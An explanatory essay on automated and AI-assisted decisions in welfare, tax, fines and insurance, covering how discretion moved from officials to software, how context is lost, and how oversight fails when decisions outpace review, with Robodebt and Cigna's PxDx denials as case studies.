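# AI-Mediated Decisions: Speed, Scale, Distance from Context, and Human Oversight

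## How decisions moved from officials to software

An AI-mediated decision is one that software makes, or helps a person make, about a particular case, such as a benefit claim, a medical scan, a job application or a suspended account. The software, called a decision system, may apply fixed rules that programmers wrote or use a statistical model fitted to past cases, and newer systems use a language model. The move from human to software decisions began decades before modern AI, in the large public agencies that pay benefits, assess taxes and collect fines. Much of the scholarship on those agencies concerns discretion, a decision-maker's freedom to fit a general rule to a particular case.

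### One claim, three arrangements

Suppose an employer cuts a woman's hours and she applies for help with her rent. In the oldest arrangement, she meets an official at the town's welfare office. The official reads her payslips, asks whether her hours are likely to be restored, and learns that she has been feeding her sister's children, which no form has a box for. The official decides, within the rules, how much that should count, and a colleague might decide differently.

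When a welfare agency moves its applications online, a claimant types her income and expenses into a form, and an officer who will never meet her checks the entries and approves an amount the computer has calculated. Finland made roughly this change in 2017. *Challenges for individual assessment in digitalised welfare administration* (Tuomola and Saikkonen, 2026) describes how the country moved basic social assistance, its last-resort support for people who cannot cover their monthly costs, from municipal welfare offices to a national agency called Kela. By 2022, about 80% of applications arrived digitally. Even when a claimant brings an application to an office, staff process it separately, without a face-to-face meeting.

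In the newest arrangement, software handles the claim without an official. It takes the claimant's earnings from the tax records and her household from the population register, applies a formula, and sends a payment or a refusal. It counts her sister's children only if a register already lists them at her address.

### From the street to the system

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over the benefits and penalties those citizens receive, such as welfare workers, police officers and teachers. They never have enough time, and the rules never settle every case, so they develop their own routines. Lipsky argued that these routines and decisions "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, when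 a parliament votes to support people who are unable to work, the officials who judge individual claims decide who counts as unable to work.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) argued that street-level officials were disappearing from some large agencies. One of its cases was the Dutch student grant system, where officials once decided whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. They knew many of the students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. They also gave girls less than boys because girls, they reasoned, could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

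The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, because printed decisions needed fixed categories, which in turn required fixed questions. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer-generated decision. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in great detail, and a new agency replaced the officials with clerks who typed in students' forms. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a reorganisation around 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, the agency got income data from the tax authorities, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear too. The organisation was becoming a system-level bureaucracy, in which staff build and link the software, run the help desk and deal with objections, but nobody handles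 ordinary cases.

Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give a warning or write a ticket, and a prosecutor and then a judge could reconsider the circumstances. Under the new system a camera photographs the number plate, police clerks enter the data, and a central collection agency's computers send the fine. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit costs a fixed sum whatever the reason. A driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing might once have persuaded the prosecutor to lower the fine, but the new law did not permit this.

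| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the computer | Records data | Assesses cases | Carries out and controls the whole process |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None, unless the citizen objects |
| People the organisation depends on | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion in applying the law | Ample | Little | None |

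Bovens and Zouridis saw much to welcome in this shift. A computer cannot see the student's car, and an official's likes and dislikes no longer affect the grant. Research in comparable agencies had also found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily, an early case of automation bias. But they worried about rigidity, because a rule that ignores circumstances can produce arbitrary results even when no official is biased.

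### Where the discretion goes

Before a computer can apply a statute, somebody has to translate it into code, deciding what counts as income, what to do with a vague word such as "reasonable", and which other agency's records to use. Bovens and Zouridis therefore regard the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who do this work as the new equivalents of street-level bureaucrats, although these staff never see a case. In the student grants system, for example, designers built one reading of the travel-expense rules into the software, and the administrative court later rejected that reading.

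*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found that system-level agencies had spread and had begun to supply one another with data. Dutch child benefit now starts with a birth certificate. The municipality registers the child, the register passes the data to the Social Insurance Bank, and the bank's software prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 the software decided 77% of cases. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the software had flagged possible fraud or because the family had ties abroad and the database lacked the facts. The result then goes to another agency, whose computers start preparing a means-tested supplement. Income tax works in a similar way. Computers decided about 90% of some 11 million annual returns, and the income they determined entered a national database that other agencies use for their own decisions. In both cases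 the software did calculations on data from other organisations, which most people would not call AI.

Zouridis and colleagues also found discretion in places that the 2002 article had not covered. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of software developers in a separate building proposed changes to the system and steered much of its development, though they had no formal authority. Data analysts at the tax administration looked for patterns that could suggest which returns to check more closely. Ministers and senior managers still had to approve a new application or a new link between databases, so formal authority had not changed. In the child-benefit and tax systems, however, after years of additions even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process, which left managers poorly placed to control those rules.

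### How far the shift has really gone

Both Dutch studies looked at agencies that are easy to automate, as their authors acknowledge. Bovens and Zouridis expected the change where the law has an if/then form, cases are numerous and similar, and the organisation is centralised. They made no prediction about teaching, nursing or policing. Outside such "decision factories" the evidence is more mixed. In a master's thesis reviewing the research, *Street-Level Bureaucratic Responses to Government Technology*, Luo (2024) concludes that the shift from street level to system level "remains largely theoretical" and that new technologies bring new forms of discretion.

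Trelleborg, a Swedish town of about 45,000 people, was the first municipality in Sweden to automate decisions on social assistance, though the shift was only partial. *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022) follows an application through each step. The claimant applies online and books a meeting with a caseworker, who draws up a plan for finding work. The software then logs into the case system as a caseworker would, copies the figures from the form, compares them with national benefit records, checks that the work plan is in operation, and issues a decision. By the town's own count, the software handled 85% of digital applications at least in part, but only 30% from start to finish. Caseworkers still reviewed complicated refusals. One manager thought the meeting about work should also count as part of the decision, a reasonable view given that the software checks for the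 plan made there.

Finland's experience suggests that officials can keep their legal discretion but use it less. Until early 2026, an officer at Kela, the national benefits agency, could cut the assistance of someone who refused work by up to 20%, or 40% for repeated refusals, provided that the claimant could still live with dignity and the cut was not otherwise unreasonable. Tuomola and Saikkonen compared six versions of Kela's guidelines and found that none explained how to judge these conditions from a digital file. Kela applied cuts at flat rates, although they were supposed to vary under the law. The researchers studied documents and did not observe officers, so they cannot say how individual officers made their decisions.

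Other researchers asked or observed the staff. De Boer and Raaphorst (2023), in *Automation and discretion*, used data on 549 Dutch inspectors and found that automation lowered the discretion the inspectors felt they had, but that this feeling did not explain the changes in how they enforced the rules. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) found that Italian front-line workers only partly used a new digital tool and kept to their usual way of dealing with clients. Zouridis and colleagues themselves report a reply to the original theory, in which Jorna and Wagenaar (2007) argued that staff in system-level agencies keep room for interpretation, but that computers hide it from managers and lawyers who used to see it through personal contact.

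How much discretion officials lose to software seems to depend on the type of work. Putri and Syahrina (2026), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, reviewed 21 case studies and found that officials lost the most discretion in employment services, where decisions were already standardised, and the least in policing. Only one of the 21 studies concerned the police, so the evidence for policing is weak. Researchers have paid less attention to the designers and analysts who are supposed to have gained this discretion. Johansson (2025), in *Research on digital discretion*, read 168 articles and criticised the field for studying how individual officials cope with technology while neglecting the politics behind the policies.

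### Who decides, and how a decision goes wrong

A person makes an assisted decision after receiving a system's score, recommendation or draft. An automated decision takes effect without meaningful human involvement. It can be hard to judge whether involvement is meaningful. The Dutch grants official of the early 1980s was formally responsible for every award, but pressing a button to accept each result is very little involvement. A score can raise the same problem. In a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

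A decision system can make two kinds of error. It produces a false positive when it reports something that is not there and a false negative when it misses something that is. If the system looks for fraud, a false positive puts an honest claimant under suspicion and a false negative lets a fraudster get paid. If it looks for eligibility, a false positive pays someone who has no right to the money and a false negative refuses someone who does. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the system was looking for.

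Writers on oversight usually describe the human's position in relation to a loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces this picture with a test of cause and effect. A human is in the loop if no decision comes out unless that person acts. A human is on the loop if decisions come out by default while the person watches and can stop or change them. The difference can be as small as whether the software waits for approval or allows a short time for a veto. The official at the button was in the loop by this test, since even a routine sign-off counts if no decision comes out without it. The position shows that a person could have prevented an error, but not whether they had the information, skill and authority to do so.

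A human over the loop sets the system's aims and limits in advance and reviews its overall results. Baum and Laux treat this as a form of being on the loop, but the separate name is useful because this person can change only future decisions, not those that have already taken effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example of a hospital that combines several positions. A radiologist checks the software's reading of a scan and corrects the report, a safety officer looks for patterns in the errors, and a committee restricts the software to certain groups of patients.

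The loop metaphor comes from engineering, where a person watches a machine's sensors and steers it. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that it describes decision systems poorly, because they draw information from many sources and do not routinely receive the outcome. This objection applies to the Dutch cases. For example, a camera that photographs a speeding car receives no report when the driver later wins an appeal.

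### Speed, scale and distance

Software decisions differ from those of the official across the desk in three ways that can be measured separately.

Speed can mean the number of decisions per hour or the time from input to effect. Ninety per cent of 11 million tax returns is 9.9 million decisions a year, or about 1,130 an hour if the computers run day and night. The time from input to effect is the time anyone has to catch a mistake before it does harm. A system can make many decisions an hour and still leave time for checking, as when an agency calculates a million assessments overnight but holds the letters for a week. A bank filter that instantly blocks cards leaves no time for checking, even if it blocks only one a minute.

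Scale is the number of cases that one rule governs. It does not depend on the size of the organisation, since a hundred officials who each interpret a rule in their own way are applying roughly a hundred different rules. It also does not require full automation. In 2018, the guidelines of Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, carried reduced payments over into later decisions by default, although the law limited each reduction to two months. That one instruction applied nationwide.

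Context is the facts about a case and its setting that bear on the right decision, whether or not anyone has recorded them. Distance is the part of that context that the decider could have learned on the spot but cannot see. To measure distance, one could take a sample of cases, send someone to look into each in person, and count the relevant facts that the decider had no way of knowing. The count would include the missing traffic sign but not the student's skill with a needle, which had no bearing on what she was owed. An official who could not see that skill would have judged her claim better.

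Speed, scale and distance from context do not have to increase together. A Kela officer applies a national rule at human speed, far from the claimant. In Trelleborg, software makes the decision, but a caseworker has already met the applicant.

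## How a person's circumstances are lost on the way to a score

Facts about a person can be lost at several points before a decision system acts. A system built on a statistical model has seven stages: the person's situation, the record of it, the variables that designers pick from the record, the outcome they train the model to predict, the score, the threshold and the action. A system of fixed rules predicts nothing and may not produce a score, but it also works from a record. Information missing at one stage stays missing at later stages unless somebody goes back and asks for it.

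### From situation to action

Suppose the woman from the earlier example, whose employer cut her hours and who feeds her sister's children, gets rent support from an agency that uses a model to choose claims for a fraud check. The children sleep at her flat four nights a week, and her hours change with the bookings at the restaurant where she works. But the population register lists the children only at their mother's address, and the tax office has only a total for her wages.

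Designers then choose which variables to use, since they cannot use every field and clerks fill in many of them badly. Suppose the designers keep the rent, the household size and the number of times a claimant has changed her declared income in the past year. The woman reports every change in her hours, as the law requires, so in the data she looks like someone who keeps correcting a false declaration.

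The model also needs a target to predict. The agency wants to predict fraud, but nobody has a list of all frauds, so designers use a list of claims in which investigators found an overpayment. This is a proxy target, a measurable stand-in for fraud. The list includes honest mistakes and leaves out fraud that nobody looked for. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found a serious case of a bad proxy in American health care. The algorithm picked patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score.

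Say the woman's claim scores 0.31. If the model is accurate, about 31 in 100 past claims that looked like hers contained an overpayment. Another claim can get the same score for different reasons, and an official who sees only the score cannot tell whether something in the file is suspicious or the file just contains little information.

A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. The agency may have set it at 0.30 simply because that produces as many checks as its investigators can handle. If so, a larger staff budget would change who comes under suspicion. What the agency does next matters at least as much as the score. A phone call takes ten minutes of the woman's time. If the agency suspends her rent support while it investigates, she could lose the flat, and about 69 of every 100 people suspended with her score would not have been overpaid.

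### Why some facts travel badly

Economists who study bank lending distinguish between hard and soft information. Stein (2002), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, calls information soft if only the person who gathered it can directly verify it. For example, a loan officer who has dealt with a company's president for years may be sure that he is honest and works hard. She can act on this if she has the authority to lend, but if she has to convince a committee at headquarters, her impression counts for little. In Stein's model, she then has less reason to get to know borrowers. Distance can therefore stop people from gathering soft information, as well as from passing it on.

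Hard information has also widened access to credit, for example by letting a shopkeeper whom the local banker dislikes try a bank in another city. Petersen and Rajan (2002), in *Does Distance Still Matter?*, found that small American firms were borrowing from increasingly distant lenders and dealing with them less in person. They attributed this to better credit records and computing, and found that distant borrowers no longer had to be the safest.

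Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information: Hard and Soft*, treat the difference between hard and soft information as one of degree. Hard information is mostly numbers, which people can store, send and compare without knowing who collected them. Soft information loses some of its meaning when it leaves the place where it was collected. A bank can harden an impression by having officers rate each borrower's character from one to five, but two officers may mean different things by a four, and the analyst at headquarters cannot tell whether they do.

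In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that economic planners rely on statistics, which leave out small differences between things in different places. He thought good decisions often depend on those differences, on "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by knowing which cargo vessels are about to sail half empty. A ship would be gone by the time a planning office learned this. Hayek wanted to leave such decisions to people on the spot, who could learn about the rest of the economy from prices. A welfare agency has no such prices, so his account of the problem applies to it better than his solution does.

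In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott used the Greek word *mētis* for the practical know-how that people acquire by working in one place for a long time. A ship's captain can cross an ocean using general rules of navigation, but near the port hands over to a local pilot who knows its currents and sandbanks. Pilots cannot put much of this knowledge into words, so a better form would not capture it. Scott also described officials reshaping the world to fit their records. German foresters who measured a forest by its timber replanted it with rows of a single species. The first crop grew well, but later ones did much worse because the foresters had never recorded the undergrowth, insects and fungi that had kept the soil healthy.

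Better technology helps with some of these losses more than others. With a fast network, Hayek's planners could learn about the half-empty ship. But the lending committee still could not verify the loan officer's impression, and the network would not give anyone the pilot's skill.

### Systems built for somewhere else

A decision system also depends on facts about its surroundings that its designers never wrote down, which makes it risky to use elsewhere. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe two mistakes. In the framing trap, designers define the system too narrowly. For example, they test whether a court's risk score predicts new arrests but leave out the judge, who may follow the score for some defendants and ignore it for others. In the portability trap, people use a tool designed for one social setting in another where its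 assumptions fail. Programmers fall into this trap easily because they learn to value code that others can reuse.

The two mistakes can combine. If another town bought Trelleborg's software for social assistance, for example, it would not get the caseworkers who meet applicants before the software decides.

In 2018 the governor of Salta, a province in northern Argentina, announced on television that a system developed with Microsoft could identify by name, five or six years ahead, girls with an 86% likelihood of a teenage pregnancy. The system used survey data from poor districts, including age, ethnicity, disability and whether the home had hot water. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires's applied AI laboratory examined the published method and found near-copies of the training cases among the test cases, which inflates a model's apparent accuracy. The survey also recorded pregnancies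 only up to the day of the interview, so it could not show what would happen to a girl five years later. Families also had reasons to hide a pregnancy from an interviewer. Brazil's federal government later arranged to try the system, although nobody had shown that its predictions held in Salta. A Brazilian town would also have had different schools, clinics and habits of answering surveys.

### Learning before or after the decision

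Even in the setting it was built for, a system will encounter cases its designers did not foresee. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, argue that officials and algorithms differ most in these cases. An official can work out what the rule is for, adjust her understanding of it, and then decide. An algorithm applies its existing decision boundary. At best, its developers adjust that boundary later, usually after someone complains about a wrong decision.

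One example is Facebook's ban on nudity. Mothers protested in 2008 when the company acted against photographs of them breastfeeding, and Facebook changed its policy to allow such pictures. As pictures arrived, its moderators debated whether it still counted as breastfeeding if the baby was not eating, or if an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. Facebook later began using trained algorithms to detect nudity, and these simply remove several of these kinds of photograph.

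The comparison makes officials look a little better than they are, because Lipsky's overworked street-level bureaucrats would often have put an odd case in the nearest familiar category. The claim also needs testing against software that does more than classify.

Some systems refer difficult cases to a person, as the Dutch child-benefit software does when a family has ties abroad. Cases that nobody expected are harder to refer. Developers often program software to refer cases when its confidence is low, but Alkhatib and Bernstein point out that an algorithm can be highly confident about something it has never encountered, such as a new slur.

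Other systems can get more information from the applicant. A fixed form covers only what its designers thought of, but a language model can choose its next question based on the last answer and consider the purpose of a rule before it decides. The claim therefore no longer holds for every algorithm, however well or badly language models recover context. Part of the claim still applies to language models, though. When Facebook's moderators settled the question about older children, they had a rule for the next such picture. A language model that handles one odd case sensibly will not treat the next one the same way unless the organisation keeps the decision and gives it some authority as a precedent.

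Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, object that algorithms rarely work alone. They draw on the French sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a state-owned industrial monopoly where rules covered nearly everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and deciding how and when to do so gave them a good deal of power. Pääkkönen and colleagues expect people to gain discretion in the same way wherever an algorithm leaves something uncertain, and they want designers to find those places and support the people who work there. The Australian government did the opposite with its debt-recovery scheme, Robodebt.

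### Robodebt

Australian income support depends on what a recipient earns each fortnight. For years the Department of Human Services had compared the earnings that recipients declared with the totals that employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch did not prove an overpayment. Each year the department picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, and a compliance officer reviewed each one and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay information.

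From 2015 the department replaced most of this work with an automated process. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described the process in an overview reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The department planned to act on 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. The government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the scheme itself.

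The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system took a person's annual wages from the tax data, spread them evenly over the fortnights of the year, and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight. The department then invited the person to explain any excess. If she could not, it treated the excess as undeclared income and demanded repayment. The system could average over a shorter period if the employer had reported one, but employers did not have to specify a period shorter than the financial year.

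A simplified example shows how this created debts that people did not owe. Suppose a recipient can earn $150 a fortnight before her benefit falls by 50 cents for each further dollar. She has no work for 13 fortnights and draws the full benefit. She then finds a job, leaves the benefit and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She has declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

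- Her annual wages are 13 × $2,000 = $26,000.
- Averaging over 26 fortnights gives $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work.
- At $1,000 a fortnight her benefit should have fallen by 50% of ($1,000 − $150), or $425.
- Over the 13 fortnights on benefit, the false debt is 13 × $425 = $5,525.

A 10% penalty, which the department called a recovery fee, would bring the total to $6,077.50. This example simplifies the real benefit rules and leaves out their allowances for people with irregular earnings.

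A second recipient could have earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, drawn the full benefit for the first 13 and declared no income. He really would owe $5,525. For both people, the department's data would show $26,000 in annual wages, 13 fortnights on benefit and no declared income. Neither a better model nor a person could have distinguished them using only those facts. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond.

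Income averaging left out when people earned their wages. This was hard information in the economists' sense, figures on a payslip, and officers had previously obtained it by asking employers. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings were unlikely for many people on benefits, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. Its 2014 analysis showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure counts differences of any size, so it does not mean that 95% of people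 owed nothing.

The scheme also shifted the burden of proof from officers, who had previously had to establish that a debt existed, to recipients, who now had to disprove it. Sometimes they needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. To push people online, the department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters and told its officers to direct callers online too.

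The department did in effect ask people about their circumstances, but it did so poorly. It sent letters to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. The department averaged the wages of the rest. Other people logged on and confirmed their annual total, which was often correct, but were not warned that the software would then divide it into fortnightly amounts. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

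### How the scheme survived, and what followed

Distance is only part of the reason Robodebt lasted four years. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission called this statement false. Newspapers published many stories of wrong debts in the summer of 2016–17, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported in April 2017 that the system's rules matched the legislation. Ministers then cited that report against their critics.

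Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, set aside a number of debts because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases as the tribunal directed but kept averaging everyone else's wages. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. Officials were corrected on individual cases and did not change the rule, whereas in Alkhatib and Bernstein's account an algorithm improves after its mistakes come to light.

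Two recipients brought cases in the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. In November the government settled the second case, the court declared that such data could not support a debt, and the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts from averaged data alone. The Royal Commission later judged the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

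In 2020 the government agreed to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. According to the Royal Commission, it refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate committee report, put the total number of people with wrongful debts at about 433,000, while SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* gives an estimate of 450,000 people affected.

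A first class-action settlement paid about $112 million in 2022. The claimants' lawyers appealed after the inquiry revealed that officials had tried to mislead investigators. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further $475 million, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share. The judge thanked two mothers who had taken part in the class actions and whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm running the settlement expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

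The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission. In March 2026 it found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used as evidence in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was too weak.

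The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended more face-to-face help for vulnerable people, a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, and a body with power to audit automated decisions. The legal framework is still unfinished. In July 2026, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government had asked the Attorney-General to lead the framework's development. By September, the government was still consulting and was unlikely to support a bill put forward by Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

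### What distance keeps out

An official who meets a claimant also learns things that should not affect the decision. The Dutch grants officials had plenty of local knowledge, and they used some of it unjustly when they gave girls less money because girls could sew. Soft information is also hard to audit. When a loan officer vouches for a borrower's character, headquarters cannot easily tell whether she has judged him well or is doing a favour for a friend.

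A person's outcome can also depend on the luck of who decides their case. Considine, McGann and colleagues note in *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* that discretion can turn one welfare programme into many, depending on the client and on which adviser the client sees. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) found that Colombian asylum applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. Differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Software that applied one rule to the same facts would remove the gap, but the rule could still be a bad one, and prejudice could still enter through the records.

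Considine and colleagues see a trade-off between consistency and attention to personal circumstances. It is greater for some decisions than for others. Dutch child benefit depends mostly on a birth and an address, which the state already records, so most parents lose little by not meeting an official, and they have less paperwork to do. But the right advice for someone looking for work may depend on a family crisis or a health problem that nobody has recorded.

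A decision-maker can also get the relevant facts without meeting the person. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer could get someone's pay details from an employer without seeing what the person looked like or what car they drove.

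## Speed: decisions that arrive faster than people can check them

Checking a decision can take time, for example when staff have to get someone's pay details from an employer. When software produces decisions faster than staff can check them, an organisation has to let cases wait, let them through unchecked, or rush the checks. Meanwhile, any fault in the software keeps producing wrong decisions until somebody notices and stops it.

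### What a fault costs before someone stops it

A short formula gives the size of the problem:

harm before a fault is stopped = decisions per day × share wrong × days to detect and stop

Harm here means the number of wrong decisions. Suppose 5% of decisions are wrong and it takes ten days to find and stop the cause. In that time, an official who decides 20 cases a day makes 10 errors (20 × 0.05 × 10), while a system that decides 20,000 cases a day makes 10,000.

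This comparison slightly overstates the software's disadvantage. It would take 1,000 officials to decide as many cases, and if each got 5% wrong, they would also make 10,000 errors in ten days. But their mistakes would have many different causes, which managers would have to find one at a time, whereas a single repair can fix a software fault for everyone. Quick detection therefore matters far more with software. To limit the errors to ten, staff would have to stop the system within about 14 minutes.

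High volume can make a fault easier to notice, since 1,000 wrong decisions a day may bring many complaints. But the fault can continue after people notice it. Newspapers reported Robodebt's wrong debts within months of its full launch, and the Australian government kept averaging incomes for almost three more years.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) compares two rates in software companies where AI programs write code, automated tests check parts of it, and an engineer has to approve each change. G is the rate at which a system generates decisions that need approval, and H is the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. As long as G does not exceed H, the engineer can read and understand a change before approving it. As G rises above H, she has less time for each change. Past some threshold she can no longer work out what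 a change does and approves it because the automated tests have passed, but the log records the same approval as if she had understood it.

Companies often respond to failures by adding more automated tests, but Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this can make human review worse. A test result is quicker to read than the code, so an engineer with no extra time reads more results and less code. She also gets out of the habit of reading code, which further reduces her capacity to review it.

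They offer an argument but no measurements, and do not estimate where the threshold lies. The idea of a sudden collapse depends on their assumption that every decision needs its own sign-off. Without that rule, an engineer who receives twice as many changes as she can check could read half of them properly and approve the rest unread, and oversight would decline gradually. Tests can also reduce her work if the company lets harmless changes through without her approval, because that lowers G.

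Reviews can be slow even when G is below H. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for the average time a case spends with a reviewer, including the wait:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here λ is the average number of cases that arrive per hour and μ is the average number the reviewer can finish per hour. The formula assumes one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around their average. A reviewer who needs five minutes per case can finish 12 an hour.

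| Cases arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time per case, including the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours |
| 11.9 | 99% | 10 hours |

Delays grow so steeply because a reviewer who is almost fully occupied has little free time to catch up after a busy spell. At 12 cases an hour the backlog never settles, so the reviewer is already overloaded when G equals H, which Romanchuk and Bondar still count as manageable. At 20 an hour, 64 cases are waiting after an eight-hour day, more than five hours of work.

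A manager can clear this backlog by cutting each review to one minute. The reviewer then finishes 60 cases an hour, and the average time per case falls to a minute and a half. If a proper check takes five minutes, few cases are properly checked, even though the performance figures look excellent.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, has used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", for more than a decade. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the news organisation ProPublica with The Capitol Forum, describes the system from internal records and interviews with former staff.

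After treating a patient, a doctor sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna's software checks whether the diagnosis is on a list of those the company accepts as reasons for that procedure. If it is, the software approves the payment. If not, the software sends the claim for denial to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former Cigna doctors said that the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

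According to the internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 of them. At five minutes each, the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, which is nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months.

Former executives told ProPublica that denying a claim in the usual way, after a nurse and then a medical director had looked at it, could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost no more than that, so Cigna had been paying for them without review. In 2014, for example, it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added it. PxDx therefore mostly replaced unchecked approvals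 rather than careful reviews, and the cost of errors could now fall on patients and their doctors instead of on whoever funded the health plan.

One of those patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected he had a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, calling the test medically unnecessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

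Cigna (2023) called the reporting inaccurate and said that PxDx helped it pay doctors faster. In a longer reply, Cigna said that it used the process for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it paid 94% of the claims automatically, and that doctors could resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. The review took place after treatment, so it did not stop anyone from getting care, and doctors in Cigna's network were not supposed to bill patients for denied claims. If the 94% applies to the same two months as the 300,000 denials, the software approved about 4.7 million claims in that time.

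Nobody has published the share of denials that were wrong, which is the middle term of the harm formula, so the harm can't be calculated. At an error rate of 1%, Cigna would have wrongly refused 3,000 claims in two months, and at 20%, 60,000. Cigna could have estimated the rate to within about three percentage points by having doctors read the files for a random sample of 1,000 denials. At five minutes each, this would have taken about 83 hours, less time than the doctors spent signing the 300,000 denials.

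Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue in March 2025, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system. The judge rejected a reading of the plans that let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage he had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors had worked this way.

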